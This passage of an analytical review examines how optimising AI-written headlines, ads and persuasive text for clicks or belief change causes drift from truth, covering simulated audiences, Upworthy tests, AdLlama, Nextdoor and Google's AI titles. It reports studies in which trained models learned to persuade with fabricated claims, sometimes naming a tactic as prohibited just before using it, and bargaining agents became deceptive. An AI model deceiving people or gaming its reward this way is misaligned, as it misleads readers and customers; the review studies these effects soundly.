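The reason for the larger effect is uncertain because the training methods and tasks both differ, but the stubborn juror probably contributed. Nearly all of the cases that the trained 4-billion-parameter model made to that juror contained false information, compared with 73 percent for a juror who started at 50 percent. Wei and colleagues also found that misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics most strongly linked to changes in the juror's belief. Logical argument was linked to these changes too, but the reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was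 honest.

Some of the tactics may work only on a simulated listener. The trained models began using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which sound better suited to a model that has to report a probability than to a person. The larger Qwen model also both played the juror and identified the dishonest tactics, so anything it misses could affect both roles.

Wei and colleagues then tried to keep the persuasion honest. Telling the models which tactics were prohibited reduced dishonest and coercive tactics by 6 to 14 percent before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes correctly identified a tactic as prohibited just before using it. Training a model to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at recognising them but hardly changed its own tactics.

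Subtracting a penalty for each prohibited tactic was more effective. It reduced the use of these tactics by more than half, though it worked better on coercion than on false or distorted claims. The penalties also limited gains in persuasion. The juror's change of mind grew by only 26 to 27 percent during training, compared with about 75 percent for the smaller model and more than 100 percent for the larger one without penalties. An operator who adds faithfulness to the score should therefore expect a bigger loss than the 2 percent in the simple selection model, at least when false claims are among the easiest ways to win.

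*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a related experiment with bargaining agents, also found that training agents for gain made them more deceptive, even though the training did not reward deception. The agents' language stayed bland, and they deceived through their offers.

### Whether simulated audiences predict clicks

All this training depends on how well a model can stand in for a reader. GPT-4o-mini played the audience in the sales and election experiments. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same model to predict click-through rates in a public archive of headline tests run by the website Upworthy. The model's raw predictions recovered only 39 percent of the effect that headlines had on real readers.

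In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) compared simulated customers with the results of 67 marketing tests at a large online retailer. They simulated 1,000 customers for each test, each modelled on a real participant. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70 percent of the time but greatly exaggerated its size. It agreed with the real test on whether to launch the new version 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

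The two studies asked their models different questions, which may explain the conflict. Persson asked for the click rate of a typical reader, while Hut and Masoero asked each simulated customer whether they would click. A simulated customer who has to read a banner and decide is already paying more attention than most people do. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) makes this point about display advertising, where someone may like a product and still never notice the ad. Simulated customers may also be too agreeable. According to research cited in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), they voice half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy.

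To pick winners, a loop needs only the right order. If simulated and real effects both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance *p* that they have the same sign depends on their correlation ρ:

$$p=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The true correlation may be higher, because the real tests were also noisy. In the selection model, a loop that used this simulated audience would get 59 percent of the click gain it would get with a perfect one.

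As with predicted clicks, some of a simulated audience's errors recur in every round because they reflect its own tastes. Suppose faithfulness is uncorrelated with real clicks but has a correlation of −0.2 with those tastes. Using the simulated audience to choose the best of five variants would then lower faithfulness by about 0.19 per round, or 1.9 after ten rounds, though selecting on real clicks would cause no loss on average.

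Operators can correct a simulation against past tests. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a post about the headline study, reports that a straight-line correction failed but more flexible statistical models closed the gap. The correction works only if simulated and real responses keep the same relationship in new tests, which nobody can verify in advance. That assumption is especially risky in an editing loop, because each round can move the text further from the headlines used to fit the correction.

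### What models add when they want engagement

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked at what models and real audiences seem to value. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. For the main comparison, they chose 900 questions and took four human answers to each, from the least to the most popular. Four models then wrote answers to the same questions, aiming for each of those popularity levels.

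Another model scored every answer for logic (claims, evidence and explicit reasoning), emotion, and expression (readable, striking or memorable wording). The table shows how each score correlated with votes for human answers, and with the requested popularity for answers by DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the four models.

| Type of question | Feature | Human answers | DeepSeek's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
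| Subjective | Logic | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Subjective | Emotion | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Subjective | Expression | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Objective | Logic | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| Objective | Emotion | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Objective | Expression | 0.20 | 0.42 |

When DeepSeek optimized for more engagement, it added more of everything, especially claims and reasoning. Among human answers, explicit reasoning was associated with slightly fewer votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real engagement is linked more to emotion and expression than to logic. They are right, but the link with emotion is close to zero and the link with expression is modest.

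The sizes of the two sets of correlations aren't comparable, because a model instructed to aim high can do so consistently, while votes also depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how many people saw it. The difference in direction for logic is harder to dismiss. A statistical model trained to predict popularity from the AI answers ranked other AI answers with a correlation of 0.95. On human answers the correlation was −0.07, and the model picked the most popular of the four no more often than chance.

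The four models also did poorly when asked to judge the human answers directly. Their average correlations with the real order ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, and a simple embedding-based predictor did better than all of them. The models weren't playing personas, so a well-built simulated audience might do better. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a model knows what readers like just because it can write fluently about it.

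However, when 100 students compared AI and human answers side by side, a majority preferred the AI answer in 60 percent of pairs, even though they usually recognised which one a person had written. Nobody posted the AI answers on the three sites, so we don't know how many votes they would have received. A reader who has to compare two complete texts may reward thoroughness that someone scrolling past would ignore. The human test of the sales pitches used the same kind of forced comparison, so its 56 percent result is weak evidence that the pitches would get more clicks.

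Making text more like popular human answers can also cause drift. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that removes excess explanation from an AI answer and rewrites the gaps. Three AI judges checked 200 of these rewrites, each the result of a single revision that was supposed to preserve the facts. On average, they found that 11 percent failed on factual consistency and 7 percent contained unsupported additions.

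### From simulated choices to real clicks

If simulated audiences value claims and reasoning more than real ones do, training on them will encourage a model to add claims, any of which could be false. Optimizing for real clicks might instead change the wording more, making a headline sharper or more dramatic. Fabrication rates from simulations are therefore poor estimates of the rates that repeated optimization for clicks would produce, and they could be too high or too low. Votes also differ from clicks, since people usually vote on an answer after reading it but click on a headline before reading the article.

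El and Zou point out that the simulation is closer to the real market when AI agents do the shopping, and that people can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which the simulated buyers could not. A buyer who orders the silicone watch case may find that it's plastic and return it, but a loop that optimizes for clicks will already have counted the pitch as a success.

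## Headlines and ads tested on real readers

### The Upworthy archive

Persson checked a simulated audience against headline tests from Upworthy, a US website that ran 32,487 tests on its visitors between January 2013 and April 2015. The published archive records about 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes how the tests worked. Editors wrote several headlines for a story, sometimes with different images, and picked the most promising ones. The site then showed each version to a random share of visitors. Visitors couldn't see the article until they clicked, so its contents couldn't affect the click rate.

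Each test resembles one round of the insole loop, except that people wrote all the candidates. The archive can show which wording attracts clicks, but not how an AI would change that wording over many rounds. It also has no plain seed draft to measure drift from, because the editors were already writing for clicks. In a test about fracking, 0.56 percent of viewers clicked on "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply". The winning headline, which 1.24 percent clicked on, presented Yoko Ono as "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking". Both headlines sound exaggerated, but the winner also features a celebrity.

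Most of the tests were too small to pick a winner reliably. Headlines got about 3,600 views on average. At a typical click rate, that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a better headline only if it draws about 60 percent more clicks. Ye and colleagues found a significant difference in just 28 percent of 140,655 pairs of competing headlines.

After publishing the archive, Matias, Munger and colleagues discovered that Upworthy probably hadn't randomized visitors properly between June 25, 2013, and January 10, 2014 (*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, 2024). The problem may affect 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the total. They alerted other researchers, who helped redo the analyses, and they concluded that no findings had changed materially.

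### What winning headlines had in common

Headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* examined 2,892 tests, taking from each the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly. When only one of the two had a question mark, that headline lost more often than it won, though the correlation was modest, at −0.17. The invented insole ad gained clicks after it was changed to open with a question, which on Upworthy would more often have reduced them.

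Numerals raised Upworthy's click rates by 5.2 percent after adjusting for other differences, according to research cited in the same paper. This could cause drift in an AI loop that learns that numerals attract clicks. If the seed draft has none, the model has to find one elsewhere or make one up.

Overall word choice also mattered. A simple classifier using only the words and two-word phrases in each headline predicted the winner 69 percent of the time.

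These features don't show whether the winning headlines were less honest, but individual tests show how a headline can gain clicks by withholding information. In one pair, 0.27 percent of viewers clicked on "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" and 1.20 percent clicked on "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree". The winner has no question mark, but it also doesn't name the superhero. The researchers chose this example partly because untrained models had predicted the wrong winner, so it may not be typical.

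### Predicting the winner

Ye and colleagues tested whether language models could replace these experiments by predicting which headline would win. The success rates in two versions of their paper are very different because the models were given different tasks. In the earlier version, a model had to pick the better of two headlines with significantly different click rates. In the later one, it had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test.

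| Predictor | Best headline in a test | Better of a clearly different pair |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4, given only a prompt | 38–40% | 57–65% |
| Embeddings with a simple statistical model trained on clicks | 46% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B trained on clicks | 47% | 83% |

An editing loop has to do the harder task because its candidates are often about equally good. Even the best predictor chose wrongly on that task more than half the time.

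Without training on click data, newer models predict clicks better than older ones, but still worse than small models trained on it. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the winner in 72 percent of clearly different pairs. Qwen3-8B picked it in 54 percent before training and about 87 percent after. A trained model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83 percent.

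The untrained models also misjudged question marks. Qwen3-8B chose headlines with question marks more often than those without, the opposite of what readers did. Opus 5.5 preferred headlines without them, but less than half as strongly as readers did. An operator who asks a model like Qwen3-8B to choose the more clickable headline may therefore get questions that readers click less.

### Moving readers toward the likely winner

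LOLA, Ye and colleagues' system, combines predictions with live testing. An ordinary A/B test splits visitors evenly until it ends, so weak headlines get as many views as strong ones. A bandit algorithm shifts visitors toward the better-performing headlines during the test. LOLA uses a type that adds a bonus to each headline's estimated click rate and shows the headline with the highest total. The bonus is large for headlines with few views, so a headline that gets few early clicks by chance can still be shown again.

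LOLA also gives each headline a starting estimate by treating the model's prediction as if it came from earlier views. Suppose a headline has received *c* clicks in *n* views, the model predicted a click rate of *p*, and the prediction counts as *m* views. The estimated rate is then

$$\hat{q}=\frac{c+mp}{n+m}$$

If *m* is 1,000 and the model predicts a click rate of 2 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, the estimate will be about 1.5 percent after 1,000 real views and 1.1 percent after 9,000. A wrong prediction matters less as clicks come in. Ye and colleagues chose *m* by trying different values on past tests.

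With few views available, LOLA earned 8 to 9 percent more clicks than Upworthy's practice of running a test and then showing only the winner. With more views, the advantage was 4 to 5 percent. These gains come from simulations that replayed Upworthy's old data, so no new readers saw the headlines.

A bandit algorithm changes which text readers see without editing the text. It makes choices more reliable, which increases both the click gain and the drift from selection. It also makes each round more efficient, so an operator could run more of them.

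### Training a headline writer on clicks

An operator can train a model to write headlines like past winners instead of testing every headline. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to write the winning texts and less likely to write the losing ones. A setting called β limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

On Upworthy's data, this sharply changed the tone of the headlines. The abstract of the talk *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that "shocking" appeared in 0.7 percent of the model's headlines before training and 43.7 percent afterwards. The training also increased hyperbole and narrowed the model's vocabulary. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

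Readers may have had only a slight preference for such words. In theory, DPO leads to the same result as the divergence penalty described earlier, so a word that adds *s* to a headline's score multiplies the odds of that word appearing by exp(*s*/β). Going from 0.7 to 43.7 percent multiplies the odds by about 110. With β at 0.1, a common choice, that requires an *s* of only 0.47. Training of this kind usually assumes that a text with a score advantage of *s* wins with probability

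$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

which here is about 62 percent. If adding "shocking" to a headline raised its chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent, full optimization could put the word in nearly half of all headlines. The real training may have used a different β and stopped short of the theoretical optimum, but the calculation shows how training can turn a modest preference into a habit.

### Hypotheses about why headlines win

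Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, developed a method to limit this effect. Before the headline writer is trained, a model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes hypotheses about why the winners did better, such as that readers like stories with a clear protagonist or details relevant to them. The method checks whether each hypothesis improves the generated headlines across the training data, then searches for the best combination. The headline writer receives the chosen hypotheses as text during training. The talk abstract and Sudhir's slides appear to describe the same method.

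According to the talk abstract, β limits how far the model moves, while the hypotheses limit its direction, which a divergence penalty does not. Because these hypotheses concern what attracts readers, they move the model toward engagement, not necessarily accuracy.

The study used 23,437 headlines. Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines 38 percent of the time and those from standard training 31.5 percent. The remaining 30.5 percent were presumably ties or votes for another option. The new method also reduced clickbait and hyperbole and preserved more of the vocabulary. Penalizing clickbait directly didn't improve all of these measures at once.

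These are measures of tone, and a headline without the word "shocking" can still misrepresent its article. Neither the talk abstract nor the slides report a score for faithfulness. The team could produce one, because it has collected the articles behind the headlines, according to Sudhir's slides. It could also estimate *r* directly for real readers by rating how accurately each human-written headline describes its article and comparing the ratings with clicks.

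Some of the evidence for individual hypotheses may be noise. Sudhir's slides illustrate the value of framing with two headlines about the death penalty, one of which had a 38 percent higher click rate. The headlines got 26 and 19 clicks from about 3,000 views each, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Combining thousands of tests reduces this problem. *Words that work* also used language models to find hypotheses in headline tests, and checked some of them on 1,600 further tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

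### Steering a headline word by word

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, try to control the tone while the model is writing. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and two smaller models adjust them. An engagement model favours tokens that fit a chosen technique, such as emotional framing, while a clickbait model penalizes tokens that make the headline look like clickbait. The adjusted score of a token *y* is

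$$\log p(y)+\lambda_{+}E(y)-\lambda_{-}C(y)$$

where *E* is the engagement score, *C* is the estimated probability of clickbait, and the two λs set how strongly each one counts.

To train the smaller models, the team took real Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o-mini write a clickbait version of each. On new examples made the same way, the clickbait model distinguished clickbait from neutral headlines almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. But only the clickbait was written by GPT-4o-mini, so the model could have scored well just by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's style. Its accuracy on clickbait written by people is unknown.

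The formula has no term for faithfulness, and the published examples suggest it might need one. One headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait penalty off, the rewrite became a question about what was behind the investment but kept the amount. With the penalty on, it dropped the amount and ended with "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", a criticism that wasn't in the original. For a headline about a government dispute over encryption policy, the penalized version added "Behind Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets", which sound more like clickbait than the unpenalized version.

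Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps headlines more faithful, but they support this with only five examples and report no faithfulness scores, human ratings or click data. The method also might not raise clicks, since several of the rewrites are questions.

The attempts to avoid clickbait also use different definitions of it. Aperstein and colleagues classify a "curiosity gap", which deliberately withholds essential facts, as clickbait. The talk abstract lists curiosity gaps among the validated reasons why content engages readers. A headline that hid Batman's name could fail by one standard and succeed by the other. Withholding facts doesn't always work, though, as Aperstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that headlines can be too vague as well as too explicit.

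### When readers preferred the writer's own words

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, tested AI editing in live emails that each promoted one user's post. The subject line had traditionally been the post's first few words. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, randomly assigned users to receive either those words or a subject line written by ChatGPT. They also trained a reward model on the clicks to choose between the two subject lines. The table shows the change in visits to Nextdoor compared with always using the first few words.

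| Source of the subject line | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes one | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts one from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between the extracted line and the opening words | +1% |

One email's subject line was the cut-off start of a post, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's alternative, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", was more informative but got 56 percent as many clicks. Zeng and colleagues think ChatGPT's version looked like marketing. The unfinished sentence may also have made people curious about what the petitioners wanted.

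Selecting by clicks worked against drift here, because the rewrites that moved furthest from the writer's words tended to lose. In the selection model, *r* would be positive. The effect also appeared in a model the team trained to write subject lines like the winning ones. The reward model scored 84 percent of that model's lines at least as highly as the post's opening words, but 72 percent of those lines were identical to the opening words. Current models might write better subject lines than ChatGPT did in 2023, so readers' preference for the original could be weaker today.

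A subject line can drift from the writer's intent even when it uses the writer's own words. One post opened with "Good morning neighbors," but the winning subject line was "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car". Even if every word of that line came from the post, the email led with a private misfortune when the writer had chosen to begin with a greeting. In the system Zeng and colleagues describe, the reward model selects the line, with no step for the writer to approve it.

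The experiment also suggests that predicted clicks are a limited guide. On average, the reward model scored the best of five ChatGPT lines 1.42 times as high as a single line. But when the team tried larger sets of candidates in live emails, it saw no clear further gain. The reward model may have overrated the lines it scored highest, although the team suspects that a technical difference added noise to that test.

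### How Meta trained AdLlama

Meta's ad-writing tool, like the insole loop, starts from a draft. An advertiser writes the draft, and a language model suggests variations. The advertiser can select, edit or ignore the suggestions, or ask for more, and can run up to five versions at once, including the original. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

The tool's first model learned to imitate example rewrites. A larger model wrote the first examples by following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "make actionable", and contractors later added more. Jiang and colleagues then trained an improved version of the imitation model to get more clicks, and called the result AdLlama.

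The team first needed a reward model to predict which text would do better. Advertisers had been testing alternative texts for years, often with the same image, title and target audience. These tests gave the team about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, with at least 2,000 views for each version. The team trained the model to give the text with more clicks a higher score, using the same formula for *P* as above.

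On new pairs, it picked the winner about 57 percent of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 with the measured differences in clicks, by the formula used earlier for simulated audiences. The true correlation is probably higher because the measurements are noisy. With 2,000 views and a 3 percent click rate, chance typically shifts each result by about 0.4 percentage points. The Upworthy models scored much higher partly because researchers tested them on pairs with clear winners.

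AdLlama then learned to maximize

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

averaged over many drafts *x* and rewrites *y*. Here *r* is the reward model's score, not the correlation in the selection model. The KL term is the familiar divergence penalty, with π standing for AdLlama and π_ref for the reference model. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads.

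This objective does not directly reward keeping the advertiser's claims. The reward model learned only which human-written texts got more clicks. Most advertisers presumably know what they sell, so the reward model had few chances to learn how readers respond to claims an advertiser would reject. AdLlama can produce such claims, and the reward model may score them as if an advertiser had made them.

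Jiang and colleagues saw over-optimization. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preferences to choose an earlier version of the model. These checks are good at catching repetitive text, but a fluent claim that the insoles keep feet dry could pass both.

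### The trial on Facebook

Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model for ten weeks, starting February 16, 2024. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 percent compared with 3.1 percent (*p* = 0.03).

The size of the gain is uncertain, as the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 percent. A comparison without statistical adjustments showed a larger gain, an increase from 3.04 to 3.44 percent. The trial compared two AI models, so it doesn't show whether AI text did better than what the advertisers would have written themselves.

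Part of the gain may have come from giving the delivery system more versions of each ad to choose from, rather than from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations, compared with 16.8 for the other group, though both groups made about the same number of ads. In the selection model, going from four versions to five raises the expected best click score from 1.03 to 1.16 standard deviations, even if the writing is no better.

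More clicks also don't guarantee more sales. Jiang and colleagues describe the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to use for training. Other signals of lasting interest may be harder to learn from text. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, a model trained on viewing records used captions to predict which of two short videos someone would watch longer, and was correct only 56 percent of the time.

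The trial was unusually well designed for measuring drift but lacked the necessary measurement. The control was an imitation model, and AdLlama was the same model trained further on clicks. Comparing both models' suggestions with the advertisers' drafts would therefore show how much drift the click training added. Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations, but no measure of truth or fidelity to the draft. The comparison would need to include rejected suggestions, because advertisers may have rejected some of those that drifted most.

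### What an advertiser's approval protects

An advertiser has to choose a variation before anyone sees it. The owner of the insole shop could reject "while stocks last" because she knows her stockroom is full.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the higher number of variations as a sign that advertisers were more satisfied with AdLlama. That may be right, but advertisers can like a text without having checked it. The political writers studied by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited AI paragraphs, even though they objected to some of the effects. An advertiser choosing among several short suggestions may read them just as quickly.

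Advertisers also have less reason than those writers to reject exaggeration. Sounding more extreme could embarrass someone stating a political opinion, but a stronger claim about insoles may bring the shop more customers. An advertiser who has to approve an ad is therefore more likely to correct a wrong price, wrong opening hours or a tone they dislike than an exaggerated claim.

Even careful approval lets some errors through when there are many variations. Suppose 3 percent of AI suggestions contain an unsupported claim and the advertiser catches half of them. An advertiser who runs 20 AI variations would have about a 26 percent chance of running at least one with an unsupported claim. If that version gets the most clicks, the delivery system will show it to more people.

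Jiang and colleagues suggest that future training could multiply an ad's predicted clicks by the chance that the advertiser will select it. This would discourage text that advertisers dislike, but it would also make their approval part of the target, so the model could learn which text they tend to accept without checking it.

### Learning from repeated feedback

AdLlama was trained only once, on past results, and not on how its own ads performed. Jiang and colleagues propose using its ads' results in further training so that the model can discover new styles and adapt to changing tastes. Repeated training could also reinforce misleading wording. If AdLlama began to drop hedges and those ads got more clicks, the next reward model would score such ads higher.

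Nextdoor already had part of such a cycle in 2023. Its system compared the reward model's predictions with new clicks every day and retrained the model if accuracy fell by more than 10 percent. But Nextdoor processed each post only once, stored the chosen subject line, and used it unchanged in about 600 emails on average. The feedback therefore affected only how the system chose between future lines.

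Clicks arrive within minutes, but misled customers may not complain for weeks. *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proposes training separate reward models on business results that arrive at different times, and tests this in numerical experiments. The insole shop could use one reward model for clicks and another for returns, so an ad promising dry feet would lose some of its reward when customers sent the insoles back.

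It is hard to collect enough returns to detect a misleading ad. Suppose 3.1 percent of people who see the ad click on it, 5 percent of those who click buy the insoles, and a misleading version raises the return rate from 10 to 20 percent. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 200 purchases per version, which would require showing each version nearly 130,000 times.

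## What has happened to published headlines

Online headlines, unlike printed ones, have click counts. Editors wrote with those counts in mind long before AI could write headlines for them, so published headlines show how much people's style changes under similar pressure to optimize.

### Two decades of online headlines

Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. According to *Journalism*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the headlines came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India*, ABC News Australia and a collection called News on the Web, which supplied about 30 million. For comparison, the team added Upworthy headlines as an example of clickbait and scientific preprint titles as a counterexample.

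The team used software to measure features that earlier research had linked to clickbait or success online, including length, pronouns, question words such as "how" and "why", sentence structure and emotional tone. Headlines grew steadily longer and, on average, more negative. Pronouns and question words became more common, as did full sentences relative to noun phrases such as "Earthquake in Myanmar". On most measures, news headlines came to resemble Upworthy's. The shift occurred at both high-quality papers and tabloids, although right-wing outlets ran negative headlines more often than left-wing or neutral outlets did.

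*Stop Clickbait* (2016) found that clickbait headlines averaged 10 words and traditional headlines 7. The clickbait headlines also used shorter words, and nearly 22 percent of them contained contractions, compared with 0.6 percent of traditional headlines. Clickbait headlines are longer because their chatty sentences need the small connecting words that traditional headlines leave out.

The study therefore covers tone and style across the press as a whole, but it has no seed drafts, so it can't measure drift in meaning or honesty.

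### Why A/B testing may not be the cause

The press release describes headlines as increasingly focused on click-through rates, but the team measured wording, not clicks or editors' aims. The abstract of *The evolution of online news headlines* makes a weaker claim, that the shift "may indicate an adaptation" to online pressures. Nickl calls the process "cultural selection", in which wording that succeeds online spreads, sometimes without writers or readers noticing. If he is right, headlines across the profession can drift toward wording that attracts clicks without anyone running an editing loop.

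Headline A/B tests could have contributed, but several other things changed over the same years. Publishing became cheaper, more outlets competed for attention, and social media algorithms began to influence which stories people saw. Writing style in general may also have changed. A stronger design would compare outlets that adopted headline testing early with similar outlets that adopted it later. If the early adopters' headlines changed sooner, testing would be a more likely cause.

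Some features may also have spread because editors believed they worked. Question words became more common in news headlines, even though Upworthy headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks. The comparison is imperfect because a headline like "Why the bridge closed" has a question word but no question mark. Still, a feature's spread is weak evidence that readers reward it.

*How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) comes closer to measuring a single human rewrite, because it compares news headlines with the tweets that the outlets wrote for the same articles. When a headline was not clickbait, the tweet was clickbait 26.1 percent of the time at online-only outlets and 25.4 percent at "hybrid" outlets, which also work offline. When a headline was clickbait, hybrid outlets toned it down in the tweet 24.8 percent of the time, but online-only outlets did so only 6.8 percent of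 the time.

Suppose an outlet kept rewording its own text at these rates. If *p* is the chance that a plain version becomes clickbait and *q* the chance that a clickbait version becomes plain, the share of clickbait settles at

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

This is 51 percent for the hybrid outlets and 79 percent for the online-only ones. The two groups sharpened plain headlines about equally often, so nearly all the gap comes from how often they toned clickbait down. Real outlets don't reword their tweets indefinitely, and errors in classifying the texts would look like changes in style. But the calculation suggests that a loop needs some way of toning the text back down, and that limiting how often it exaggerates isn't enough.

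### AI-written titles in Google Discover

Google's AI-written headlines are a more direct case, because Google put new headlines on articles that journalists had already titled. They began in Discover, the personalised feed in Google's smartphone app. *Google AI summaries start to roll out in Discover in US* (Waugh, 2025) reported in July that AI summaries had launched there. By December, some users were also seeing AI-written headlines.

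Google first told the technology site The Verge that the headlines were "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users", intended to make topics easier to digest before people followed the links. PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* quotes the statement. In January 2026, Google said the headlines were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* gives the full statement, in which Google adds that an overview's title reflects several sites and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline".

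That is accurate in a narrow sense. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that Google groups several outlets' stories into a "trending topic" and has an AI write one title for the group. But the card showing that title looks much like an ordinary news item, with one outlet's picture that opens that outlet's story when tapped. The notice that AI wrote the text is behind a "See more" button, so a reader could easily take the title for the publisher's own.

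In the best-known error, Discover promoted a PCMag article under the title "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the article reported the opposite, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

People had also been writing confusing headlines about drones. *Headlines on Chinese Drones May Mislead* (McNabb, 2026) warned that reports that the government had dropped a plan to crack down on Chinese drones didn't change the Federal Communications Commission's ruling. Flying's *FCC Partially Reverses Foreign Drone Ban* reports that the commission also partly reversed the ban, though not for the Chinese manufacturer DJI. An AI that writes one title for several stories could have merged developments like these, which would explain the error without a preference for clicks.

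### The test in Search

In March 2026, Google confirmed to The Verge that it was also testing AI-written titles in ordinary search results, for news articles and other websites. Gruber (2026) quotes The Verge's report that the new titles appeared with no sign that Google had replaced the originals. Google called the experiment "small" and "narrow" but wouldn't disclose its size.

Google's test aimed at matching titles to people's searches and "facilitating engagement with web content", according to its statements in 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*. Google also said that any product based on the test would not use generative AI. By April, it had told CJR that it had no plans to launch the feature but would run similar experiments.

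Google had been changing titles in Search for years, as Pixel Envy's *In a ‘Test’, Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines* points out. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis that found Google had changed 61 percent of more than 80,000 page titles, and a follow-up that found 76 percent. Those older systems follow rules and choose among existing text, such as a page's main heading or the words other sites use to link to it, so a changed title may still be one the publisher wrote. The AI, by contrast, could produce wording that appeared nowhere in the article.

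Discover has meanwhile moved further toward AI-written content. In October 2026, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) described job listings for teams that would generate and recommend such content. The next month, *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) reported on an internal roadmap for a feed that could cover events before any journalist had. Such an item would have no human draft, so it couldn't drift from an author's intent, though it could still contain errors.

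### What the new titles changed

The table shows five published headlines, some shortened here, with Google's versions. The first three appeared in Discover and the last two in Search.

| Published headline | Google's title | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Valve's Steam Machine … don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | A warning about a likely price became a false announcement |
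| "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds …" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | Advice not to expect a benefit became a false claim of harm |
| "Radeon RX 9070 XT Outsells … On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | A result from one shop lost its limits |
| "I used the 'cheat on everything' AI tool and it didn't help …" | "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" | The criticism disappeared |
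| "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" | "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again" | A dry joke became a jeer at marketing staff |

Four of the five titles lost or reversed a qualification. The full originals were 10 to 17 words long and Google's titles were 4 to 7, so shortening may explain much of the damage. A four-word title that must also name the product has little room for a phrase like "Don't expect".

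The cut in length also runs against the long-term trend of human headlines growing longer as they came to resemble clickbait. That is only weak evidence against optimization for clicks, because a short title can also make people curious. For example, "Steam Machine price revealed" implies that the article gives a price, which it didn't. The Decoder points out that Google's own rules for Discover reject clickbait, and PC Gamer complains that Google discourages publishers from saying something has been "revealed" when it hasn't.

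### Whether clicks shaped the wording

There appears to be no public evidence that Google chose titles based on clicks or rewrote any title repeatedly. In the Search case, Google told CJR that a language model had generated The Verge's title from text on the article page. Each title therefore seems to come from the source in one step, so an error in one would not carry into the next. The examples show drift in meaning and tone after a single rewrite, but they can't show whether drift builds up over repeated rewrites.

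Selection may still have operated on the system as a whole. If Google compared feeds with and without AI titles and kept the AI titles because people responded better to them, that was one round of selection on a method of writing, much like an operator choosing a prompt by its results. Such a comparison is plausible because Google runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year, but "user satisfaction" could mean clicks, survey answers, time in the app or something else.

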